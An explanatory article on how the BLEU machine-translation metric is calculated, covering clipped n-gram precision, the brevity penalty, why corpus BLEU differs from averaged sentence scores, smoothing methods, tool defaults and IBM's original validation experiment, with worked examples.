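# How BLEU scores a test set: pooled n-gram precision, the brevity penalty, and why the result is not an average of sentence scores

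## How BLEU is calculated

BLEU, short for bilingual evaluation understudy, is an automatic score for machine translation. A program compares a system's output with one or more human translations of the same text, counts the words and short word sequences they share, and turns the counts into a number between 0 and 1. Kishore Papineni, Salim Roukos, Todd Ward and Wei-Jing Zhu devised it at IBM in 2001, and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes it as the field's standard measure for over two decades. Of the 345 recent machine translation papers surveyed in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024), 341 reported BLEU. About a tenth reported COMET, the most popular of the newer metrics that use a neural network to score translations.

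BLEU can be calculated by hand for one sentence. For a whole test set, a program adds up the counts from every sentence before dividing, so the test set's score is not the average of its sentences' scores.

### Why IBM proposed an automatic score

Before BLEU, researchers compared translation systems by asking people to rate the output, usually for adequacy (how much of the meaning came through) and fluency (how well the text read). In *BLEU*, the July 2002 conference paper that introduced the method, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues objected that such ratings were expensive, took weeks or months, and required human labour that could not be reused for the next system. Developers change their systems daily and need to find out quickly which changes are bad ideas.

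Ratings were also hard to compare. In another 2002 paper, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues pointed out that the raters, texts and criteria changed from one evaluation to the next, so it was unclear whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point one. They wanted a measure that was automatic or extremely cheap, that others could replicate, and that agreed well with human judgement. Ideally, it would also predict what imperfect output could still be used for and help developers find a system's faults.

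BLEU still needs professional translators, but they translate the test set only once, and after that each new system costs almost nothing to score (Papineni, 2002, *Machine Translation Evaluation*). IBM presented BLEU in July 2001 at a meeting of TIDES, a language technology programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, recounts that DARPA then commissioned NIST, the US standards institute, to build a scoring tool based on it. The 2002 conference paper on BLEU won a Test of Time award in 2018 from NAACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and Lee and Petrov (2018), in *Google at NAACL*, credited the metric with making experiment cycles much faster.

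### Tokens, n-grams and references

A program first splits each text into tokens, which are words and, in most implementations, punctuation marks. The IBM researchers normalised the text only by ignoring capitalisation. NIST's tool also split most punctuation from the words but kept figures such as "1,000" whole.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Single tokens are called unigrams, pairs are bigrams, and runs of three are trigrams. A sentence of 18 tokens contains 18 unigrams, 17 bigrams, 16 trigrams and 15 4-grams, because each increase in n leaves one fewer starting position.

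The human translations are called references, and the system's output is often called the candidate. A test set is divided into segments, usually of one sentence but sometimes of a few. An n-gram in a candidate segment counts as a match only if it appears in a reference for that segment. Its position within the segment doesn't matter.

The IBM group modelled BLEU on word error rate, which had served speech recognition well, and the main change they made was to allow several references. Word error rate compares a transcript with the one correct transcript. Papineni thought it would be enough for translation too if each sentence had a single correct version. But two good translators will choose different words and word orders, and a fair measure has to accept either choice.

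### Clipped precision

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Simple precision can give a worthless translation a perfect score. Papineni and colleagues showed this with a candidate consisting of the word "the" seven times and two references, "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven tokens occur in a reference, so the simple unigram precision is 7/7.

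Their remedy treats a reference word as used up once a candidate word has matched it. For each n-gram, a program finds the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference and cuts the candidate's count down to that number if it is higher:

clipped count = min(count in the candidate, largest count in any one reference)

The first reference has "the" twice and the second has it once. The limit is the highest count in any one reference, which is two, so the clipped precision is 2/7. The denominator still counts all seven words, so each surplus "the" lowers the precision. Without clipping, a system could raise its score by repeating phrases it was confident were right.

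The paper's more realistic example is an 18-word candidate translation of a Chinese sentence: "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military always obeys the ...". Of the three references, the first opens with "It is a guide to action that ensures that the military", the second contains "which" and "always", and the third ends with "of the party". Words in the candidate can match any of the three.

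| n | n-grams in the candidate | matches after clipping | clipped precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 (every word except "obeys") | 17/18 = 0.944 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 10/17 = 0.588 |
| 3 | 16 | 7 | 7/16 = 0.438 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 4/15 = 0.267 |

The four matching 4-grams are "It is a guide", "is a guide to", "a guide to action" and "ensures that the military". Clipping does not reduce any counts here, since the candidate has "the" three times and two of the references each have it four times.

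A single unmatched word lowers precision far more for longer n-grams. "Obeys" prevents a match for one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams. This is why the IBM group took unigram matches as a sign of adequacy and longer matches as a sign of fluency. A translation with the right words in a jumbled order keeps its unigram matches but loses most of its longer ones. For comparison, the group gave a poor 14-word translation of the same sentence, with a unigram precision of 8/14 and a bigram precision of only 1/13.

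### From one sentence to a test set

Suppose the test set has S segments. For segment i, write m_n(i) for the number of n-gram matches after clipping and t_n(i) for the number of n-grams in the candidate. The precision for the test set is

p_n = (m_n(1) + m_n(2) + … + m_n(S)) / (t_n(1) + t_n(2) + … + t_n(S))

BLEU matches and clips n-grams within each segment, then sums the clipped matches and the candidate n-grams over the whole test set before dividing once. In *Bleu*, the IBM research report that preceded the conference paper, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001) called the result a "word-weighted average" of the sentence precisions rather than a sentence-weighted one. A 40-token segment adds 40 unigrams to the denominator of p_1, while a four-token segment adds four. The imbalance grows with n, and for p_4 the long segment adds 37 4-grams while the short one adds one. A three-token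 segment has no 4-grams, so it doesn't affect p_4.

SacreBLEU, a scoring program that many researchers use so that their results are comparable, reduces each segment to ten whole numbers in its *bleu.py* file: the candidate's length, the reference length, four counts of matches and four counts of n-grams. For the "guide to action" sentence, both lengths are 18, the match counts are 17, 10, 7 and 4, and the n-gram counts are 18, 17, 16 and 15. The program adds up each of the ten numbers over all segments and applies the BLEU formula to the totals, without scoring any segment separately.

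Papineni and colleagues expected the score of a single sentence to mean little. If a system writes "East Asian economy" and every reference has "economy of East Asia", the system loses longer n-gram matches even though its phrase is good. They argued that BLEU only needs to agree with human judges over a whole test corpus, where such mismatches affect all systems alike and largely cancel out when the systems are compared. This argument assumes a fairly large test set, references in more than one style, and systems that paraphrase equally often.

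### Combining the four precisions

BLEU combines a test set's four n-gram precisions, for n from 1 to 4, into one number. The IBM group tried a plain weighted average and got encouraging results. In their 2001 report, they added that this average matched human judges better when the unigram precision had a low weight. This is because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows.

The SacreBLEU documentation includes an example of this pattern from a full test set, the English-to-German output of one system on news from 2017. The precisions for unigrams through 4-grams are 54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 per cent. Each precision after the first is between 49 and 58 per cent of the one before. In a plain average, unigrams would contribute more than half of the total, and a large relative change in 4-gram precision would have little effect.

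Logarithms turn a constant ratio into a constant step, so BLEU averages the logarithms of the precisions and then converts back. This is the same as taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product:

exp((ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ln p_3 + ln p_4) / 4) = (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

The general formula allows any maximum n-gram length N and any positive weights that sum to one. The standard version uses N = 4 and equal weights. For the "guide to action" sentence, the product 17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15 is 0.0648, and its fourth root is about 0.505.

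With a geometric mean, a 10 per cent rise in any one of the four precisions raises the score by 2.4 per cent. Doddington described this as equal sensitivity to proportional differences at every n. The 2001 report describes the metric as becoming more sensitive to longer n-grams. Both are right, because matches of long n-grams are scarce, so one more of them is a bigger proportional gain. In the worked sentence, one extra 4-gram match would raise the score from 0.505 to 0.534, while one extra unigram match would raise it only to 0.512.

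Doddington objected that counts of longer n-grams are low and so fluctuate, and that the geometric mean passes this fluctuation on to the score. He suggested an arithmetic average instead, and NIST's variant of the score, which he presented in the same paper, also gave more weight to rarer and so more informative n-grams. The IBM group favoured the geometric mean partly because it agreed slightly better with their human judges than the best arithmetic average they found. A maximum n-gram length of four also agreed best, with three and five close behind. These comparisons used only five translators, two of them human, which is a small sample for settings that almost everyone has since kept. On French and Spanish texts, Papineni and colleagues later found that shorter n-grams tracked adequacy better and longer ones tracked fluency better, so no single maximum length is best for every purpose.

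Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, the score is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. The poor translation of the "guide to action" sentence shares no trigram with any reference, so NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing, gives it a BLEU of 0 even though eight of its words match. Programs can avoid this by smoothing, or replacing a zero count with a small positive one. One of NLTK's smoothing methods gives the same translation 0.037. The IBM group considered a zero precision extremely rare in a test corpus of reasonable size. Pooling makes it rare because a single matching 4-gram anywhere in the test set keeps p_4 above zero.

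### The brevity penalty

Precision alone favours short output. A system that translated the "guide to action" sentence as just "of the" would have a unigram precision of 2/2 and a bigram precision of 1/1. Overly long output needs no separate penalty, because each surplus word adds to the denominators without adding matches.

Precision is usually paired with recall, which here would be the share of the reference's words that the candidate includes. With several references, recall can favor a worse translation. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of three references, "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of the reference words than "I always do", but it is plainly the worse translation, because a good translator picks only one of the possible words. Grouping synonyms across the references would allow recall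 to be measured on concepts instead, but the references differ in length and order, and Papineni and colleagues judged the computation too complicated. They kept only what they called a recall on length, meaning that a candidate should be about as long as a reference.

Let c be the total length of the output over the whole test set, and r the effective reference length. To find r, a program takes for each segment the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate, and adds these up. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words and the candidate has 12, the segment contributes 12 (some tools use other conventions). The brevity penalty is then

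BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

At c = r the second line also gives 1, so the curve has no jump.

| length ratio c/r | BP | a score of 0.300 before the penalty becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 0.949 | 0.285 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.268 |
| 0.8 | 0.779 | 0.234 |

For small shortfalls the loss is close to proportional, so output that is 5 per cent too short loses about 5 per cent of its score. The penalty then steepens, and for the two-word candidate "of the", whose closest reference has 16 words, it is exp(−7), or about 0.0009. Doddington thought small differences in length should matter less. NIST's variant has a flatter penalty near a length ratio of 1 and a harsher one at lower ratios, reaching 0.5 when the output is two thirds as long as the references, where IBM's formula gives 0.607.

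The brevity penalty, like the precisions, is calculated from totals over the whole test set. Papineni and colleagues decided against averaging sentence-level penalties because that would punish length deviations on short sentences harshly. Suppose a test set has two sentences whose references have 5 and 25 words, and the system produces 4 and 26. The first sentence alone would have a penalty of exp(1 − 5/4), or 0.779, for one missing word, and the average over the two sentences would be 0.889. Over the whole test set, the output and the references both have 30 words, so the penalty is 1. Papineni and colleagues wanted to allow this variation because a translator may well make one sentence shorter and the next one longer. However, a system can also drop words from some sentences without a brevity penalty if others are long enough to make up the total, although the surplus words will lower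 precision unless they happen to match.

### The complete score

Putting the parts together gives the definition of 2002:

BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

Taking logarithms gives ln BLEU = min(1 − r/c, 0) + (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ln p_3 + ln p_4)/4, where the first term depends on the output's length and the second on its n-gram precisions.

The "guide to action" candidate has 18 words, and its closest reference also has 18, so BP is 1 and the score is the earlier geometric mean, 0.505. NLTK computes 0.5045 for the same sentence. The score is 1 only when every n-gram matches and the output is not too short. In practice, this requires a translation nearly identical to one of the references, and even professional translators do not score 1.

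The score for the German output in SacreBLEU's documentation is calculated the same way, with larger totals. The system produced 62,880 tokens and the references contain 61,287, a length ratio of 1.026, so BP is again 1. The geometric mean of the four n-gram precisions (54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7) is 20.8. This is the BLEU score on SacreBLEU's scale of 0 to 100, equivalent to 0.208 on the original paper's scale of 0 to 1.

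## A small test set scored both ways

Averaging sentence scores is a different calculation from BLEU and can rank a different system first, though writers sometimes describe a test set's BLEU score as that average. In *What do the metrics mean?*, a critique of automatic scoring for interpreting, Downie and Moorkens (2026) write that each sentence's score "is averaged for a larger text to give a document-level score". They also describe n-grams of one to three words and a brevity penalty "for very short sentences". The 2002 definition uses n-grams of up to four words, and its penalty depends on how long the whole output is relative to the references, so a three-word translation of a three-word reference isn't penalized for being short. Their main argument, that automatic scores leave out the social context of interpreting, doesn't depend on these details.

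### Two systems, two segments

Take a test set of two segments, one of 10 tokens and one of 40. Systems A and B both produce output exactly as long as the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 throughout. System A reproduces the short reference word for word and does badly on the long segment. System B is mediocre on the short segment and fairly good on the long one. Their clipped matches are:

| | unigrams | bigrams | trigrams | 4-grams |
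|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10-token segment | 10/10 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 |
| A, 40-token segment | 20/40 | 12/39 | 7/38 | 4/37 |
| B, 10-token segment | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 |
| B, 40-token segment | 32/40 | 25/39 | 19/38 | 15/37 |

Mean sentence BLEU scores each row separately and averages the results. System A's short segment scores 1. For its long segment, the product of the four precisions is 0.500 × 0.308 × 0.184 × 0.108 = 0.00306, and the fourth root is 0.235. The mean of 1 and 0.235 is 0.618.

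System B's short segment gives 0.600 × 0.444 × 0.250 × 0.143 = 0.00952, with a fourth root of 0.312. Its long segment gives 0.800 × 0.641 × 0.500 × 0.405 = 0.104, with a fourth root of 0.568. The mean is 0.440, so A is well ahead.

For corpus BLEU, add the matches and the n-grams of the two segments before dividing:

| n | n-grams in the output | A's matches | A's precision | B's matches | B's precision |
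|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 0.600 | 38 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 48 | 21 | 0.438 | 29 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 46 | 15 | 0.326 | 21 | 0.457 |
| 4 | 44 | 11 | 0.250 | 16 | 0.364 |

System A's four precisions multiply to 0.0214 and System B's to 0.0762. The fourth roots are 0.382 and 0.525. B leads by 0.14 on corpus BLEU, although A led by 0.18 on the mean of sentence scores.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. System B matched 38 of the 50 words and System A matched 30, but A got one of the two sentences exactly right and B got neither. The two scores differ in whether they give equal weight to each word or to each sentence.

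### Weighting by length

The mean of the sentence scores gives each segment half the weight. In the pooled counts, the short segment supplies 10 of the 50 unigrams (20 per cent) and 7 of the 44 4-grams (16 per cent). A leads by 0.688 on the short segment and B leads by 0.333 on the long one, so a weighted average of these sentence scores favours A only if the short segment has more than about a third of the weight. Its weight in the mean is above that threshold, but its share of the pooled counts is well below it.

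It is possible to keep the sentence scores and change only the weights. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, did this when they needed a test-set score built from sentence scores. They multiplied each sentence's score by its reference length, added up the products and divided by the total reference length. Here that gives

A: (10 × 1 + 40 × 0.235) / 50 = 0.388

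B: (10 × 0.312 + 40 × 0.568) / 50 = 0.517

Both figures are within 0.01 of corpus BLEU, and B again scores higher, so nearly all of the reversal in this test set comes from the weights.

Two real sentences in the notes to NLTK's scoring code show the same effect on a smaller scale. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, combine the 18-word "guide to action" candidate, which scores 0.5045, with an 11-word candidate, "he read the book because he was interested in world history". The only reference for the second has the same words with the two halves swapped: "he was interested in world history because he read the book". Every word matches, along with 9 of 10 bigrams, 6 of 9 trigrams and 4 of 8 4-grams, for a score of 0.740. The mean of the two sentence scores is 0.622, but corpus BLEU is 0.592 because the better sentence is shorter. The programmers use the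 statistical terms micro-average for the pooled calculation and macro-average for the mean of sentence scores.

### Averaging before or after the geometric mean

Even when two segments have equal length, and so equal weight, the pooled score can differ from the mean of the sentence scores. Suppose both segments have 10 tokens, and a system matches 8, 6, 4 and 2 n-grams (for n = 1 to 4) in the first and 4, 2, 1 and 0 in the second. The sentence scores are 0.525 and 0, because the second segment has no matching 4-gram, and their mean is 0.263. The pooled precisions are 12/20, 8/18, 5/16 and 2/14, and their geometric mean is 0.330.

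A zero makes the gap large, but the two scores usually differ even without one. If the system translated the weaker segment perfectly, corpus BLEU would be 0.775 and the mean of the sentence scores 0.763. The pooled score is higher in both cases, and it is never lower than the mean when segments have equal lengths and there is no brevity penalty.

The proof needs only the fact that a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Let x_n be the precision of one segment for n-grams of length n and y_n the precision of the other. Since the segments have the same number of n-grams, the pooled precision is (x_n + y_n)/2. Write G for the geometric mean of four numbers, one for each n. Then

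G(x) / G(x + y) = the geometric mean of the four fractions x_n / (x_n + y_n), which is at most their arithmetic mean

G(y) / G(x + y) = the geometric mean of the four fractions y_n / (x_n + y_n), which is at most their arithmetic mean

For each n the two fractions add up to 1, so the two arithmetic means also add up to 1. Adding the lines therefore gives

G(x) + G(y) ≤ G(x + y)

Halving all four numbers halves their geometric mean, so dividing both sides by 2 turns the left side into the mean of the two sentence scores and the right side into corpus BLEU. If neither segment has a match for some n, the earlier division would be by zero, but then the mean and corpus BLEU are both zero. Adding one segment at a time extends the result to any number of segments. The mean and corpus BLEU are equal when, for example, every segment has the same four precisions.

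A function is concave if its value at an average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. The geometric mean is concave, and BLEU takes it after averaging the precisions, instead of taking it for each sentence and then averaging the scores. Averaging sentence scores therefore lowers a system's score more if it does very well on some segments and badly on others.

This guarantee fails when segment lengths differ. System A, for example, has a mean sentence score of 0.618 but a corpus BLEU of 0.382. However, applying the same inequality to match counts instead of precisions shows that corpus BLEU is at least a weighted sum of the sentence scores. Each segment's weight is the geometric mean of its four n-gram totals, divided by the same quantity for the whole test set. The 10-token and 40-token segments have weights of 8.43/46.95 = 0.179 and 38.48/46.95 = 0.820,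 close to their shares of the words. The resulting lower limits are 0.372 for A and 0.522 for B, compared with actual scores of 0.382 and 0.525. Corpus BLEU thus behaves like an average of sentence scores weighted by length, plus a small amount that comes from concavity.

### Pooled lengths

The examples so far had no brevity penalty. Now suppose two references have 20 tokens each, and a system moves the second half of the first sentence into its translation of the second, so its outputs have 10 and 30 tokens. The outputs and references both total 40 tokens, so the penalty for the test set is 1. Scored alone, the first segment has a penalty of exp(1 − 20/10), or 0.368. The second has a penalty of 1, because BLEU gives no bonus for extra length to offset the first segment's loss.

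Suppose also that every n-gram in the first output matches its reference, so its precisions for n = 1 to 4 are 10/10, 9/9, 8/8 and 7/7. The second output contains its whole reference plus ten words that don't match, so its precisions are 20/30, 19/29, 18/28 and 17/27.

| | first segment | second segment | mean of the two | pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| geometric mean of precisions | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.824 | 0.729 |
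| brevity penalty | 0.368 | 1.000 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| BLEU | 0.368 | 0.648 | 0.508 | 0.729 |

Without brevity penalties, the mean sentence score would be higher than the pooled score, because the short, perfect segment would count as much as the long one. Applying the penalty to each sentence instead puts the mean more than 0.2 below corpus BLEU. The pooled score seems fairer here, because the system omitted nothing and only moved a sentence boundary.

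Pooling the lengths usually softens the brevity penalty, but not always. The penalty is a concave function of the length ratio above one half and convex below it. So if the references have equal lengths and every output is at least half as long as its reference, the test-set penalty is never harsher than the average of the sentence penalties. For very short outputs, it can be harsher. For example, outputs of 2 and 10 tokens, each with a 20-token reference, have penalties of 0.0001 and 0.368, which average 0.184, while the pooled penalty is exp(1 − 40/12), or 0.097.

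### Why single sentences often score zero

A sentence has a 4-gram match only if it shares at least four consecutive words with a reference. A ten-word translation that differs from its only reference in the fourth and eighth words, perhaps because the translator chose synonyms, matches 8 of 10 unigrams, 5 of 9 bigrams and 2 of 8 trigrams. Its longest matching run is three words, so it matches none of its seven 4-grams and its BLEU is 0. With n-grams of up to three words, as in Downie and Moorkens's description, it would score 0.481.

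*Computing and reporting BLEU scores*, a guide for machine translation researchers, warns that a single sentence very often scores 0.0 and that BLEU is really defined only for a corpus. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (Lin and Och, 2004) lists these zeros among BLEU's faults, because developers also want to score single sentences to find where a system goes wrong.

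Because BLEU pools n-gram counts over the whole test set, a version that is useless on most individual sentences can still work on the set. *ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004) compared versions with different maximum n-gram lengths on the output of eight Chinese-to-English systems. With n-grams of up to 12 words, every output sentence shorter than 12 words would score zero by itself. Over the whole test set, this version's scores still had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of fluency, within 0.01 of the highest figure reported. The usual four-word version, at 0.86, was not statistically worse, though the uncertainty ranges were wide with only eight systems.

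### Smoothing

Lin and Och needed sentence scores for an experiment that used no human ratings. They had a translation system produce 1,024 candidate translations for each of 872 Chinese sentences, mixed in the human references, and ranked the whole list with each metric. A good metric should put the references near the top. With unsmoothed BLEU, many candidates would have tied at zero.

To fix this, they added one to the number of matches and one to the number of n-grams for every n above 1. They left the unigram counts alone, so a translation with no matching word still scores zero. With this smoothing and n-grams of up to four words, the human references ranked 237th on average, compared with 363rd for unigrams alone. Smoothed BLEU therefore still scored more than 200 machine translations above the typical human one.

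Ten years later, Chen and Cherry compared this method with six others, three of which they invented. (They credited the add-one method to Lin and Och's other 2004 paper, which does not contain it.) The table applies each method, with Chen and Cherry's parameter settings, to the ten-word sentence with two words that differ from the reference, whose matches are 8/10, 5/9, 2/8 and 0/7.

| method | what it does | score |
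|---|---|---|
| none | keeps the zero | 0 |
| 1 | replaces a match count of zero with 0.1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | adds one to matches and n-grams for n above 1 | 0.376 |
| 3 | replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on | 0.298 |
| 4 | works like method 3, but with smaller counts for shorter translations | 0.292 |
| 5 | averages each match count with those for n − 1 and n + 1 | 0.330 |
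| 6 | mixes trigram and 4-gram precision with an estimate from shorter n-grams | 0.310 |
| 7 | applies method 4 and then method 5 | 0.356 |

In method 2, the fractions become 8/10, 6/10, 3/9 and 1/8. Their product is 0.02, and its fourth root is 0.376. Method 3, from NIST's scoring tool, changes only the 4-gram precision, from 0/7 to 0.5/7, and the score is 0.298.

Chen and Cherry designed method 4 because short translations have small denominators, so the same invented count raises their precision more. In their formula, the first replacement count is one-fifth of the natural logarithm of the translation's length in tokens, which is 0.46 for 10 tokens and 0.74 for 40. The problem is pronounced with add-one smoothing, which gives a 10-token sentence with no matching 4-gram a 4-gram precision of 1/8, and a 40-token sentence with none 1/38.

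Method 5 assumes that match counts for neighbouring values of n should be similar. It starts with a count for n = 0, which Chen and Cherry set at one more than the number of matching words. Method 6, by Jianfeng Gao and Xiaodong He, predicts the trigram precision by assuming that precision falls from bigrams to trigrams by the same ratio as from unigrams to bigrams. It predicts the 4-gram precision in the same way, from the fall between bigrams and trigrams. It then computes each of these two precisions as if the sentence had five extra n-grams that matched at the predicted rate.

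The choice of smoothing method can change which of two translations scores higher. Another ten-word translation shares only one run of four words with its reference, so its matches are 4, 3, 2 and 1. It scores 0.263 without smoothing, and methods 1 and 3 don't change that because none of its counts is zero. It scores higher than the sentence above, which has eight matching words, under method 1 (0.263 to 0.200), but lower under method 2 (0.340 to 0.376) and method 3 (0.263 to 0.298).

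Some smoothing methods also change scores when no n-gram match count is zero. Lee and colleagues score the "guide to action" candidate against only the first of its three references, which gives 0.412 without smoothing. Methods 1, 3 and 4 leave that score unchanged, method 6 gives 0.414, method 2 gives 0.445, and methods 5 and 7 both give 0.491, an increase of almost a fifth. The guide *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* cautions that smoothing introduces biases that may be hard to notice.

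Chen and Cherry tested the methods on data from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. They set the parameters on the 2008 entries and then scored about 585,000 pairs of translations from 2012 and 2013, covering translation between English and French, Spanish, German, Czech and Russian. Each pair contained two translations of the same segment, which human judges had compared. Chen and Cherry left out the pairs that judges had tied and checked whether BLEU preferred the same translation as the judge, counting a tie in BLEU as half right. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

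For translation into English, τ rose from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. For translation out of English, it rose from 0.119 to between 0.178 and 0.187. Method 7 did best in both directions, but every smoothing method gave most of the gain. Into English, these values mean that method 7 agreed with the judges on about 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent without smoothing and 50 per cent for guessing.

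The choice of smoothing method mattered even less for ranking whole systems. When Chen and Cherry averaged smoothed sentence scores by length, the rank correlation with the human ranking was the same across methods in 13 of 14 cases. They explain that every method still gives a low score to a sentence that needs smoothing, so all seven lower the scores of the same systems. No method was consistently better when they tuned translation systems on the smoothed scores.

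### What scoring programs do by default

A program's default smoothing hardly affects corpus BLEU, because the summed counts are almost never zero, but it greatly affects sentence scores. SacreBLEU uses method 3 by default. Its command line also offers method 1, method 2 and no smoothing, and it records the choice in the signature printed with each score. NLTK doesn't smooth by default. When an n-gram count is zero, it prints a warning and replaces the precision with the smallest ordinary positive number the computer can store, so a sentence with no 4-gram match scores around 10^−77. TorchMetrics, a PyTorch library, follows SacreBLEU's method but doesn't smooth by default.

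Segments of fewer than four tokens cause a separate problem because they have no 4-grams. With SacreBLEU's default settings, a three-word translation identical to its reference scores 0 out of 100. An option called effective order limits the calculation to the n-gram lengths that the translation contains, which raises the score to 100. The option is off by default, but the program logs a recommendation to turn it on when someone scores a single sentence. It is also off by default in the version distributed by Hugging Face, and the same recommendation appears in its documentation.

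For the two 10-token segments with matches of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 4, 2, 1, 0, both NLTK and SacreBLEU compute a corpus BLEU of 0.330 (SacreBLEU prints it as 33.0). The average of the sentence scores is lower than this with NLTK's defaults (0.263) and higher with SacreBLEU's (0.347).

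## The IBM experiment with five translators

The evidence that won acceptance for BLEU came from a small experiment at IBM. Papineni and colleagues collected five English translations of about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories. Three came from commercial translation systems (S1, S2 and S3) and two from people (H1 and H2). H1 was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, and H2 was a native speaker of English. Against two professional reference translations, the systems scored 0.0527, 0.0829 and 0.0930, and the people scored 0.1934 and 0.2571.

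### The judges

Twenty judges, none of them a professional translator, rated all five translations of 50 randomly chosen sentences on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ten were native English speakers, who judged only how fluent and readable the English was. The other ten were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years.

The English speakers rated the five translators in the same order as BLEU. They rated S2 above S1 by 0.326 and S3 above S2 by 0.114, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. The corresponding BLEU gaps, 0.0302 and 0.0101, have a ratio of 3.0 to 1. The Chinese speakers also rated S3 slightly above S2, but their ratings of H1 and H2 did not differ significantly, although the BLEU gap between them is six times the gap between S2 and S3. Papineni and colleagues suspected that the Chinese speakers, who could read the source, cared more about meaning and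 forgave H1's less fluent English.

BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the five points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

### What a correlation over five points can show

Correlations this high would be very unlikely if BLEU were unrelated to the judges' ratings, but how close the relationship is remains much less certain. Graham and Liu (2016), in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics*, pointed out that the original case for BLEU rested on only five systems, and recommended estimating the uncertainty of such correlations with a standard formula, Fisher's transformation. Applied to IBM's figures, it gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.85 to 0.999 for the English speakers and 0.51 to 0.997 for the Chinese speakers. Even these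 intervals assume that the five were a random sample from a single population, which is not the case because three were weak machines and two were people.

The wide gap between machines and people accounts for most of the correlation. A metric that gave 0 to every machine and 1 to every person could not distinguish between machines, yet its correlation with BLEU's five scores would be 0.95, and its correlation with the English speakers' ratings would therefore be at least 0.88. A high coefficient over these five points is thus weak evidence that BLEU can rank systems of similar quality, which is what developers use it for. BLEU correctly ranked S2 and S3, the only close pair of machines, but a random guess would be right half the time.

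Doddington had more translators, six commercial systems and seven professionals translating from Chinese. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was much lower among the professionals than among the machines. He thought this might be because the differences between professionals are subtler.

The IBM group had also used the English speakers' ratings to choose the maximum n-gram length, so the 0.99 correlation is not an independent test of that choice. They did run an independent test on 19 Arabic documents, with the settings already fixed and a single reference, and reported a correlation of 0.98 with the ratings of 16 English speakers. That test also covered only five translators, two of them human.

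### Splitting the test set into blocks

The gap of 0.0101 between S2 and S3 might have depended on which 500 sentences IBM chose. A test set gives each system only one BLEU score, which isn't enough to measure how much the score would vary. Papineni and colleagues therefore split the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and calculated BLEU for each block.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
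| BLEU on all 500 sentences | 0.0527 | 0.0829 | 0.0930 | 0.1934 | 0.2571 |
| mean of the 20 block scores | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.192 | 0.256 |
| standard deviation of the block scores | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| t-statistic against the column to the left | – | 6 | 3.4 | 24 | 11 |

The t-statistic is the average difference between two systems' scores on the same block, divided by the standard error of that average. A value above 1.7 is significant at the 95 per cent level, and all four comparisons have values well above that.

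S3's mean block score is only 0.009 higher than S2's, less than half the standard deviation of either system's block scores. The difference is still significant because blocks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. The t-statistic of 3.4 implies that the 20 differences between the systems' block scores have a standard deviation of about 0.012. If the two systems' scores had varied independently, that standard deviation would have been about 0.032 and the t-statistic only 1.3.

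Averaging the scores of 500 sentences would not have worked, because many of them would have been zero. In *Interpreting BLEU/NIST Scores*, Zhang, Vogel and Waibel counted 1,336 matching 4-grams in one system's translation of 878 Chinese sentences, or about 1.5 per sentence. Even if the matches were scattered at random, more than a fifth of the sentences would have none. The true share is probably higher because matches come in clusters. Five matching words in a row, for example, contain two matching 4-grams. At that rate, a block of 25 sentences would have about 38 matches. Blocks also vary less in length than sentences, so weighting them equally distorts the result less.

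All five block means are slightly below the scores for the full test set, as expected from the concavity of the geometric mean. The shortfall is 2 to 3 per cent for the machines and under 1 per cent for the people. It is larger for the machines because they have fewer long matches, so their 4-gram precision varies more from block to block relative to its size.

### Two references or four

H2's translation scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, an increase of about a third. An additional reference can add matches but never remove any, and the number of n-grams in the candidate stays the same. Papineni and colleagues therefore warned against even rough comparisons between scores based on different numbers of references.

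The five translators still ranked in the same order when the group kept only one reference for each news story, picked at random from the four available. The group concluded that a large test set with single references would do, provided that the references came from more than one translator.

### Resampling the test set

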